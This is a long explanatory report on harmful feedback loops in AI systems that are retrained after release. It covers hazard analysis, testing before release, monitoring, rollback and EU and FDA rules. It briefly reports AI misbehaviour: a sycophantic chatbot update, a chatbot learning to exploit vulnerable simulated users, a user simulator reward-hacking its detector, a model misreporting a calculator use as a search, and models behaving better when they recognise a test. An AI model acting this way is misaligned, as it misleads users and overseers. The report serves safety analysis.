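A long list of hazards also does no good unless someone acts on it. An STPA might have helped OpenAI's testers state their unease about the sycophantic GPT-4o update precisely, for example as "the company approves a version that flatters users at their expense", but someone would still have had to delay the launch because of it. Rismani and colleagues warn that a poor analysis can itself cause harm by justifying an unsafe design or falsely reassuring outsiders.

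A fair test would give independent teams the design documents for a system that later failed, without telling them about the failure, and compare what they find using STPA with what they find using an ordinary review. To measure harm directly, a large company could randomly assign its products to STPA or ordinary review and count serious incidents, though these might be too rare to give a clear answer.

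### What does it cost?

In the warfarin study, the SWIFT workshop took two hours and the HFMEA workshop took six, including lunch. Each had five participants, so the workshops took 10 and 30 hours of staff time. These figures exclude the facilitators' time and the time spent preparing the diagram, which came from an earlier study.

STPA can take much longer. If the homework chatbot has five controllers with three control actions each, analysts have to check each of the 15 actions in four ways, which makes 60 combinations. If each combination produced one unsafe action with four possible causes, they would have 240 scenarios to write and review.

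In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Mylius advises AI companies to start with one or two people and a single threat. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks, and later analyses could reuse parts of the first. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes software that uses language models to automate repetitive parts of the work. That could save time, but people would still need to supply local facts, such as that a school's teachers test every three weeks.

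According to Dobbe and Wolters, organisations generally want to automate the development and release of models as far as possible, to speed it up. A company that retrains its model every week can't repeat a manual analysis of its feedback loops each time. It could instead revisit the relevant part of the analysis whenever it changes the reward signal, the source of feedback or the group of users, and check regularly that its other assumptions still hold.

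### General-purpose models

The homework chatbot is an easy case because the company knows who uses it and why. People may use a general-purpose chatbot to do homework, draft legal letters and talk about a bereavement. An STPA must give a context for every unsafe control action, and the developer of such a chatbot can't list every context.

One response is to narrow the analysis. Rismani and colleagues studied image generators only as storyboarding tools, and Mylius recommends a narrow context for a first trial. A narrow scope produces specific safeguards but misses hazards in other uses. Another response is to make the analysis more abstract, as Carlucci and colleagues did because a detailed model would have been too dense to manage. But an abstract hazard such as "the model pleases users at the expense of their interests" applies to almost any chatbot and gives little guidance on what to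 change.

Dividing the work may be more practical. The developer knows which user reactions become rewards, how often it retrains and who can stop a release, so it can analyse that part of the loop for all uses. Companies that build products on the model can analyse how their own customers use it, if the developer tells them which feedback it trains on and gives them a way to report harm. If the homework company had built its chatbot on another firm's model, it would have to send teachers' test marks to the people at that firm who choose the reward signal.

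## What can tests before release detect?

A hazard analysis can suggest that a feedback loop will cause harm, but this is hard to check before release because the loop hasn't started. Nobody has reacted to the new version yet, and no later version has trained on those reactions. A test therefore has to imitate the loop or run it on a small scale. More realistic tests can detect more kinds of harm, but they take longer and expose more people to any fault.

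### Fixed prompts

The quickest test scores the new model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, so developers can compare versions directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests built from real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. On sexual content, the share of acceptable responses fell from 85.7% for the previous model to 80.6%, a statistically significant drop, and OpenAI applied an extra safeguard outside the model.

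Fixed tests reveal only the faults that someone thought to test for. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Fixed tests also can't show how a conversation would develop, because the user's messages are written in advance. Common Sense Media (2025) assessed chatbots as mental health support for teenagers and found that strong performance on single messages masked failures in longer conversations.

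### Simulated users

A language model can play the user and respond to each answer, so a test can run for many rounds. The simulated users can also rate the answers and supply data for retraining, as in the experiment where a chatbot learned to target 2% of its users.

Simulation can cover other kinds of loop too. *Long-Term Risks in ML Systems* presents FairSense, a tool that builds on Biswas and colleagues' framework. FairSense generates many possible futures for a system and its surroundings, then identifies which factors affect the outcome most, so a team knows what to monitor. Its results, like those of the Baltimore policing simulation, depend on assumptions about how people behave.

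Several recent studies have tested those assumptions for chatbots. In τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who were too cooperative. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. The agent completed fewer tasks with the four models specially trained to imitate people than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models struggled to follow the task instructions.

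When testing for feedback loops, simulated users' reactions matter as much as their messages. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, including on whether they would use it again. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real chatbot conversations with simulated ones about the same tasks, and also found that simulated users gave much more positive feedback. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that ordinary chatbots playing users rarely ended a conversation, and that larger models were no better at the role. A test with such users could easily miss a loop in which people give up on a system that serves them badly.

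Simulators also represent some groups less accurately than others. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria for similar customer-service tasks. In the US, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer relying on simulated users would therefore have estimated the agent's success rate less accurately for the group it served worse. Changing only the model that played the user also moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

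User simulators are improving. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained one to fool a detector of simulated users. It produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. To be valid, a conversation had to cover at least 80% of the task's requirements, and at least one of three detectors had to classify the user's messages as written by a person. In early experiments with a fixed detector, the simulator learned to fool it by using longer messages and fewer turns, a form of reward hacking, so the researchers retrained the detector throughout.

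A model that simulates users can write like them without reacting like them. *UXBench Pro* (2026) gave simulators examples of what real users had written. The simulators' messages became more similar to the users' own for 11 of 12 models, but their explicit feedback became more realistic for only 3 of the 10 models with complete results.

Checking whether a simulated user's beliefs change realistically is even harder. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built simulated users from people's Reddit posts to track delusion-related language in long conversations, because those people's real chatbot conversations were not available. Such a test can show how a model responds to signs of delusion, but not whether the person would have come to believe its replies. Simulated users are better suited to comparing many versions of a system cheaply. Zhou and colleagues recommend repeating a smaller set of tasks with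 real people to see whether the conclusions hold.

### Running the new model silently

A developer can also run a new model alongside the old one on real cases, while acting only on the old model's output. This tests the new model on current data without exposing people to its mistakes.

However, silent running can make the wrong replacement look accurate when the old model influences outcomes. In the earlier hospital example, the retrained model that predicts a 15% risk would look accurate while running silently, because the old alarm would still prompt the treatment that keeps the rate at 15%. The error would appear only after the new model took over and the alarm stopped.

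OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a similar method for chatbots. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the current model's last reply and has the new model write another, which no user sees. Automatic graders count unwanted behaviour in these replies to forecast how often it will occur after release, and OpenAI later checks the forecasts against real traffic. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

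Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better because of it. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and almost 100% of traditional tests.

The method predicts the direction of large changes better than it predicts exact rates. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at behaviours whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's difficult fixed prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search.

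Each replay covers only one reply, which is the method's main weakness for studying feedback loops. The rest of the conversation took place with the old model, so a replay can't show a user and the new model gradually reinforcing each other's beliefs. To measure one effect of changing use, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's replies in conversations from before and after its release. They found that differences between the conversations would have caused errors of no more than a factor of about 2.5. This is reassuring about a single update, but changes could still build up over many updates.

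Outside researchers can use the same method with public conversations. When OpenAI tried it with WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data.

### Staged releases and rare harms

In a staged release, a developer gives the new version to a small share of users, such as 1%, and expands the release if nothing goes wrong. If the developer chooses those users at random and compares them with everyone else, the first stage is also an A/B test. Real users' complaints, departures and unexpected uses can reveal faults that a simulation missed. But a small, short trial is unlikely to detect a rare harm.

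If a harm occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, a developer needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, because the chance of seeing none in n conversations is 0.999ⁿ. Someone must also recognise that case as harmful.

One case does not show that the new version is worse than the old one. To detect a rise in the rate of harm from p₁ to p₂, the number of conversations needed in each group is about

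n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. If the harm doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% of conversations, the test needs about 23,500 conversations in each group. Real tests are often harder than this:

| Complication | Conversations needed in each group |
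|---|---|
| None | 23,500 |
| Half of the extra harm also reaches people with the old version | 110,000 |
| An automatic grader misses 10% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations | 220,000 |
| Only a tenth of the harm appears before the test ends | 235,000 |
| Half of the extra harm spreads, and only a tenth of all harm appears in time | 1.1 million |

Harm can spread from the group with the new version to the group with the old one when pupils pass a chatbot's answers to classmates, or when programmers share code that a model wrote. The group with the old version then gets worse too, so the difference between the groups shrinks. Assigning whole schools or companies to one version reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent groups to compare.

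The formula also assumes that conversations are independent. If 23,500 conversations came from 1,175 people with 20 each, and the harm always affected the same people, the test would include only one or two affected people with the old version and two or three with the new one.

OpenAI has enough users to test for small changes in rare harms. The Decoder reported that OpenAI estimates about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of emotional dependence. If a new version raised this by a tenth, to 0.165%, 120,000 more of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would show these signs. A test would need about 1.1 million people in each group to detect that increase, which is a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. A homework company with 20,000 pupils could not detect a change that small.

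These tests also have an ethical limit. Rarer harms require larger groups, but detecting a doubling with the same reliability takes about 47 cases in the group with the new version, whether the harm affects 1 person in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. About half of those cases would have occurred anyway, but if the harm is death, nobody could justify a launch test designed to wait for that many cases.

### Running the loop on a small scale

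A longer A/B test can detect slower harms, but the product may change before the test ends. OpenAI updates ChatGPT's models so often that it could replace a version before a six-month test of that version finished. Testing how a developer updates the model can be more useful, for example by comparing weekly retraining on users' ratings with no retraining.

In such a test, each group needs its own model, trained only on that group's reactions. If everyone's ratings trained a single model, both groups would get the same faults. Each group also needs more than one loop, because chance can send identical loops in different directions, as it did in the urn model of two areas with equal crime rates.

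The homework company could divide 40 schools at random into eight sets of five. It could retrain a separate model for each of four sets, keep the original model in the other four, and compare exam results after a year. If retraining made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 70 chance that the four retrained sets had the four worst results. However, each retrained model would learn from only five schools' ratings, so the results might differ from what would happen with all 40.

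Another option is a holdout group, a small random group of users who keep an old version while everyone else gets updates. Comparing this group with other users shows the total effect of many small updates, including a gradual decline that no single test would detect. The company also gets reactions to a model that hasn't trained on recent feedback. But people in the holdout group still read posts and use code that newer versions helped produce, and a company shouldn't leave them with a version it knows to be unsafe.

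Making some decisions at random can preserve similar evidence when a system affects what its developers later observe. For example, a lender could approve 200 randomly chosen applicants whom its model would have refused. If 30 of them defaulted, the lender would estimate the default rate among refused applicants at 15%, with a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points. It could then check whether the model's predicted default rate for them was too high. The lender bears most of the cost of this experiment, though defaulting also hurts the borrower, whereas a hospital that randomly withheld alerts would be putting its patients at risk.

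### What developers test before a launch

Developers now test chatbots for emotional dependence as well as for prohibited content. The GPT-5.5 Instant tests from May 2026 covered mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. They used adversarial simulated users, as the later GPT-5.6 tests did, and counted every reply that broke OpenAI's policies instead of checking only the final reply.

The new model did worse on emotional reliance than its predecessor, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI also saw no increase in undesirable responses in an online experiment. It released the model and said it would keep investigating the disparities between the two kinds of test. The company published no threshold with the emotional reliance result, so outsiders can't tell what result would have blocked the launch.

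As with GPT-5.6, results from prepared conversations can differ from live measurements because the prepared conversations are closer to a worst case than ordinary use. OpenAI notes in its report on GPT-5.1 that live measurements can also capture changes in users' behaviour.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's mental health tests measure whether a response breaks a policy, not whether it helps or harms the user. A chatbot could follow every policy and still make someone slightly more dependent on it with each conversation.

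OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests for users under 18, including one for emotional reliance. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that could block the model, followed by a period of restricted use, but both applied to its use inside the company.

Anthropic tests its models for sycophancy and for how they respond to people discussing suicide and self-harm. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, but that change does not automatically protect people who use the same models through another company's product. The later Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations, but Anthropic found that it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often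 than other recent Claude models.

In these examples, worse results led to extra safeguards or further monitoring instead of a cancelled launch. That can be reasonable if the safeguards work, but it makes monitoring after release more important.

### Monitoring and rollback

Some harms can appear only after release. Publishers and fraudsters have little reason to adapt to a system until many people use it. Other harms take years to develop, or begin when someone introduces a second system that affects the first one's data, as in the simulations with two hospital models.

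Monitoring after release can't prevent the first cases, but it can limit how many follow. Suppose a product has 10 million users and an update harms 1 in 100,000 of them each week. That is about 100 people a week, so withdrawing the update after two weeks instead of ten would spare about 800 people.

To act that quickly, a developer has to decide before release what to measure, what result would trigger a response and who can withdraw the version. At least some of the measures should be independent of the reward signal. For example, the homework company could track marks in class tests and how many pupils in each group stop using the chatbot.

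OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools. This monitoring is most useful for detecting harmful actions by the model itself. A gradual change in a user's beliefs may never lead to an action that such a monitor would flag.

Rollback works best when the developer has kept a version from before the fault began. The developer also has to remove the user reactions collected while the faulty version was in use, or the next model may learn the same behaviour from them. Rollback doesn't undo the model's effects on users. In the experiment on X, for example, the effects of the ranked feed persisted after it was turned off.

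### Tracking new harms through social media

Companies' monitoring may miss harms to people who don't use their products, or harms that nobody has thought to measure. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for finding such harms in social media posts. Most of the researchers work at Google.

They collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used one of Google's Gemini models to analyse them in four steps:

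1. The model selected 575,000 posts about harm from AI.
2. It summarised each post and recorded details such as who was affected.
3. It extracted short descriptions of the problems, merged similar ones and organised the most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
4. It assigned every post to one or more of these categories.

Some results were more specific than existing lists of AI harms. Posts about AI agents taking unwanted actions or creating security risks increased sharply in early 2026. Another subcategory, with about 8,500 posts, concerned grief over the loss of an AI companion. Those posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, and again when it retired the model in February 2026. Withdrawing a model can therefore cause harm, even when there are good reasons to do it. Rowe and colleagues suggest advance notice, a gradual withdrawal and a way for users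 to export their conversations.

The researchers report that the effects of these product changes appeared in the data within days. But they created the categories from all 18 months of posts, so the study does not show that the method would have recognised this kind of grief as a new problem in August 2025.

The model also made errors in the first step. Researchers checked 50 posts that it had selected and 50 that it had rejected. Only 70% of the selected posts described a harm from AI. The paper reports that the model found 97% of the relevant posts in this sample, which implies that it wrongly rejected one. But overall, the model rejected about nine times as many posts as it selected. If 2% of all the rejected posts were relevant, it found only about 80% of the relevant posts and missed about 100,000. One error is too few for a precise estimate, but the 97% figure probably overstates the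 share of relevant posts that the method finds.

Post counts also can't show how common a harm is, because they rise when more people use AI or when a problem gets attention in the news. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and more than 70% of the posts described harm to the person posting. The method is best at detecting problems that people notice and want to discuss, especially after a sudden change. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery has no reason to complain about it, and a borrower who doesn't know that a model rejected their application can't post about it.

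## What do laws and standards require of systems that change after release?

Product safety law is mostly written for products that stay the same after approval. If a developer retrains a system every week, the version people use in June may be twenty updates past the one that was checked in January. Requiring a new approval for each update would be slow, but the first approval would mean almost nothing if later versions never needed one.

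Laws in the European Union and the United States let a company describe future changes in advance and have them assessed along with the original product. The company can then make those changes without another assessment, but a significant change outside the plan needs a new one. Unlike the voluntary hazard analyses described earlier, these rules are binding, but they cover only some kinds of system, and most of the EU rules don't apply yet.

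### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets its most demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as credit scoring, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) explicitly covers feedback loops. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

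The EU AI Act's wording leaves unclear which retrained systems count as continuing to learn. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, describes continuing to learn as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions. That fits a model that retrains itself every Sunday, but perhaps not one that engineers retrain by hand once a year, even if both models train on data they have influenced.

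It is also unclear which outputs count as biased. When a hospital alarm prompts treatment that works, its warnings were correct but still distort the next model's training data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance, but some harmful loops cause no visible disruption. In the radiotherapy example, the model's measured accuracy improved while more patients died.

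Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 43*) requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". If the system continues to learn after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) determined and documented them at the first assessment. A lender's supplier could therefore document a plan for monthly retraining on new repayment records and never need another assessment for that retraining, even if people from one district gradually stopped applying.

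For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, including credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself. The same company then plans the retraining, approves the plan and decides whether a later change falls outside it. Medical devices often need an outside assessor, but Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* points out that it isn't clear how the Act and the medical device rules together apply to a device that keeps learning.

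### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. That could cover the earlier case in which a kidney-injury model altered the data used by a model that predicted death.

According to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, this monitoring is key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn. The recital excludes from it sensitive operational data held by police forces. If patrol records fall under that exclusion, a supplier of policing software may not learn where officers went, which it needs to know to correct for a runaway loop.

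Providers must also report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to health or a breach of fundamental rights. According to the law firm CMS, a report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. This requirement suits sudden failures better than slow feedback loops. If a credit model becomes slightly less accurate for one group each month, there may be no single day on which an incident occurred.

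### The ban on predicting individual crime

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or a personality assessment. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

PredPol, the best-known example of a runaway loop, forecast crime by place, which the ban doesn't cover. Place-based forecasting isn't named in the Act's list of high-risk uses either, so Article 15(4), the provision on feedback loops, probably wouldn't apply to it.

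### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months for the uses listed in the Act and by one year for AI in regulated products.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans, including the one on individual crime prediction | 2 February 2025 |
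| Duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

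Article 15(4) is among the postponed duties. The articles on monitoring and incident reports are in a different chapter, which formally began to apply in August 2026. But these articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In practice, the monitoring duties don't seem to cover any systems yet.

One provision about feedback loops, Article 4a, already applies. It allows companies to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This could help a developer find out which groups are abandoning a product. The article states that it creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk.

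A main reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others. Until more appear, providers have no officially recognised test for whether they have reduced a feedback loop "as far as possible". The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027.

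High-risk systems released before the relevant date are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A supplier could release a credit model in November 2027, retrain it every month by the same method, and argue that its design had never changed, even if its decisions had changed a great deal. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

### The FDA's change control plans

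The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed procedure. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed it to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes. It explains whether each will happen automatically or by hand, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
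- **Modification protocol:** This covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the acceptance criteria in advance, and if a new version fails them, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the change.
- **Impact assessment:** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and the cumulative effect of them all.

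The FDA's current guidance (2025) keeps these three parts. It also keeps a decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*.

The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its device will generally be "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize the device or seek an injunction. A manufacturer that follows its plan documents each update in its own records and doesn't have to send the FDA a new application.

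The FDA recommends that manufacturers compare each new version with the original as well as the previous one, which can expose a gradual decline. It also recommends that they assess changes in combination. OpenAI tested the GPT-4o changes separately, so its tests could not assess their combined effect.

The guidance does not give the number of devices with authorised plans. The FDA recommends describing each plan in the device's public summary, so researchers could use the summaries to count them.

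### How a harmful update could pass

In one of the FDA's examples, the manufacturer of an intensive-care alarm plans to retrain its model to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity (the share of deteriorating patients it detects) within a set margin of the original's. If the new version meets both conditions, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. The manufacturer would need to apply again if it wanted to advertise that the retrained model could also predict instability before it began, because the plan did not cover that use.

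Suppose a hospital's alarm has a plan of the first kind, with a margin of five percentage points. The manufacturer tests the new version on 10,000 patients' records collected while the old alarm was in use. The old alarm sounds for two groups, A and B. Prompt treatment prevents 90% of deteriorations in group A but makes no difference in group B.

| Patients | Number | Deteriorate with the alarm | Deteriorate without it |
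|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 20 | 200 |
| Group B | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Everyone else (no alarm) | 8,500 | – | 80 |

The records contain 700 deteriorations. The old alarm caught 620 of them (88.6%) and produced 880 apparent false alarms. Because only 4% of group A deteriorated, the retrained model rates those patients as low risk and sounds the alarm only for group B. It catches 600 of the 700 (85.7%), with 400 false alarms.

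Sensitivity has fallen by 2.9 points, which is within the margin even after allowing for chance, and false alarms have fallen by more than half, so the update passes. When the hospital installs it, 200 patients in group A deteriorate instead of 20, and the alarm's actual sensitivity is 68%. The more effective the treatment was, the fewer deteriorations the records contain and the more easily the harmful version passes.

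The FDA recommends keeping test data separate from training data, but that doesn't help here because the old alarm influenced both. Comparing the new version with the original on these records doesn't help either.

The guidance includes dozens of sample questions for manufacturers, but none is directly about whether the device's alerts changed the outcomes in the new data. Some cover closely related issues, such as whether errors in the reference standard (the best available record of each patient's true condition) are correlated with the device's own errors.

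A careful manufacturer could still write a plan that would prevent the harm. The plan could require the manufacturer to record every alert and treatment, and require the new version to catch patients who would deteriorate without an alarm, using the methods described earlier for estimating untreated risk. The manufacturer could also release the update on one ward first. About ten of the first 25 patients from group A would deteriorate instead of one, which could trigger a rollback under a rule agreed in advance. The FDA's sample questions cover monitoring by subgroup and criteria for rolling back. The procedure can therefore catch this loop, but only if the manufacturer or an FDA reviewer thinks of it.

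### Voluntary standards and companion chatbot laws

Two widely cited standards apply to more kinds of system but have no legal force of their own. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations monitor systems after release, collect input from users and plan for incidents and changes. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on how to assess an AI system's possible effects on people and society, and when to repeat the assessment. Neither standard specifies what results would block an update.

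Some US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship with the user. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires operators to remind users at least every three hours that the companion is not human. California requires operators to give a similar reminder to users they know are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break.

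These reminders address long sessions but not the training that may encourage them. An early version of California's bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging greater engagement, but legislators removed that provision. Neither state requires a company to test a new version before releasing it.

From July 2027, California will require chatbot operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That figure will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users were in distress or if the chatbot became better at recognising distress.

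### Would a chatbot update trained on ratings trigger a review?

Even once it is in force, Article 15(4) would not normally apply to an update like the sycophantic GPT-4o, because a general-purpose chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system. The EU does require the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Its voluntary code of practice for those companies includes harmful manipulation among these risks, but is mainly concerned with influence over large populations or important decision-makers. The company releasing the update would make the first judgement about whether everyday flattery qualified.

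The Act also bans some manipulative systems, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if they are likely to cause significant harm. These bans can apply even if the company didn't intend the effect, so they might cover a chatbot that had learned to target vulnerable users, as in the experiment where 2% of simulated users were exploitable. But a user who is merely trusting or lonely may not fit the legal categories, and the bans don't require anyone outside the company to examine an update before release.

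The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, is now solely responsible for enforcing the Act on most products, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also built the underlying model. It can demand information, inspect premises, and order a company to provide access to a system or preserve documents. But no rule requires companies to send it A/B test results or expert testers' concerns automatically, so it has to know to ask for them. In April 2025 those were the two most informative pieces of evidence, and they conflicted.

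In the US, the FDA's plans would apply only if the chatbot counted as a medical device. A company could comply with the California and New York laws by keeping its suicide protocol and reminders, no matter how flattering the new version was.

Social media feeds get more scrutiny in the EU. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess their risks every year and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also pay for independent audits. A ranking change as large as Facebook's in 2018 could well require an assessment before launch. The platform would write the assessment itself, but auditors and the Commission could examine it.

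There has been little enforcement aimed at feedback loops. Article 15(4) doesn't apply yet, so nobody can have broken it. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots and how they make money from engagement. The FTC did not find in those orders that any company had broken the law. The lawsuits described earlier are still the main attempts to hold chatbot companies responsible in the US.

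### Would stricter review delay fixes?

The main argument against reviewing more updates is that many updates make a system safer, and review would delay them. OpenAI replaced its sycophantic model in about 24 hours, and Cursor can correct a faulty reward within a few hours of finding it. If a regulator took two weeks to approve each correction, users would have the faulty version for two weeks longer. Small companies may also struggle to afford the reviews. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the recent amendments postponed this problem without fixing it.

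Whether review is worthwhile depends on what an update contains. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault that would harm 1,000 people before the company found it, an average of 50 people per update. A review that caught half of these faults would spare an average of 25 people per update. But if the review delays each update by two weeks, and a typical update also fixes a problem that harms ten people a week, the delay would harm 20 people, which cancels most of the benefit. If the problem harms 20 people a week, the delay would harm 40, and the review would do more harm than good.

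Regulators don't have to treat every update alike. They could let a company restore an earlier version or patch a security flaw immediately and explain it afterwards. They could require review before release only for changes that create or alter a feedback loop, such as a new reward signal, a new source of user feedback or a new group of users. Under this rule, OpenAI would have needed review before training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, but not before rolling back that update. Companies create or alter feedback loops less often than they release new versions, and delaying a new reward signal seldom leaves anyone in danger.

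Companies could also get approval for a method of updating, as they do under the FDA's plans, and then release new versions as quickly as the method allows. This would suit Cursor, which releases many versions using much the same procedure. To prevent a gradual decline, the approval would have to limit the total change from a fixed earlier version.

Exempting urgent fixes is also risky, because a company in a hurry can choose the wrong fix. OpenAI's rollback, for example, restored a version that was also sycophantic. A requirement to test the restored version within a few days and send the results to the regulator could have revealed this without delaying the rollback.
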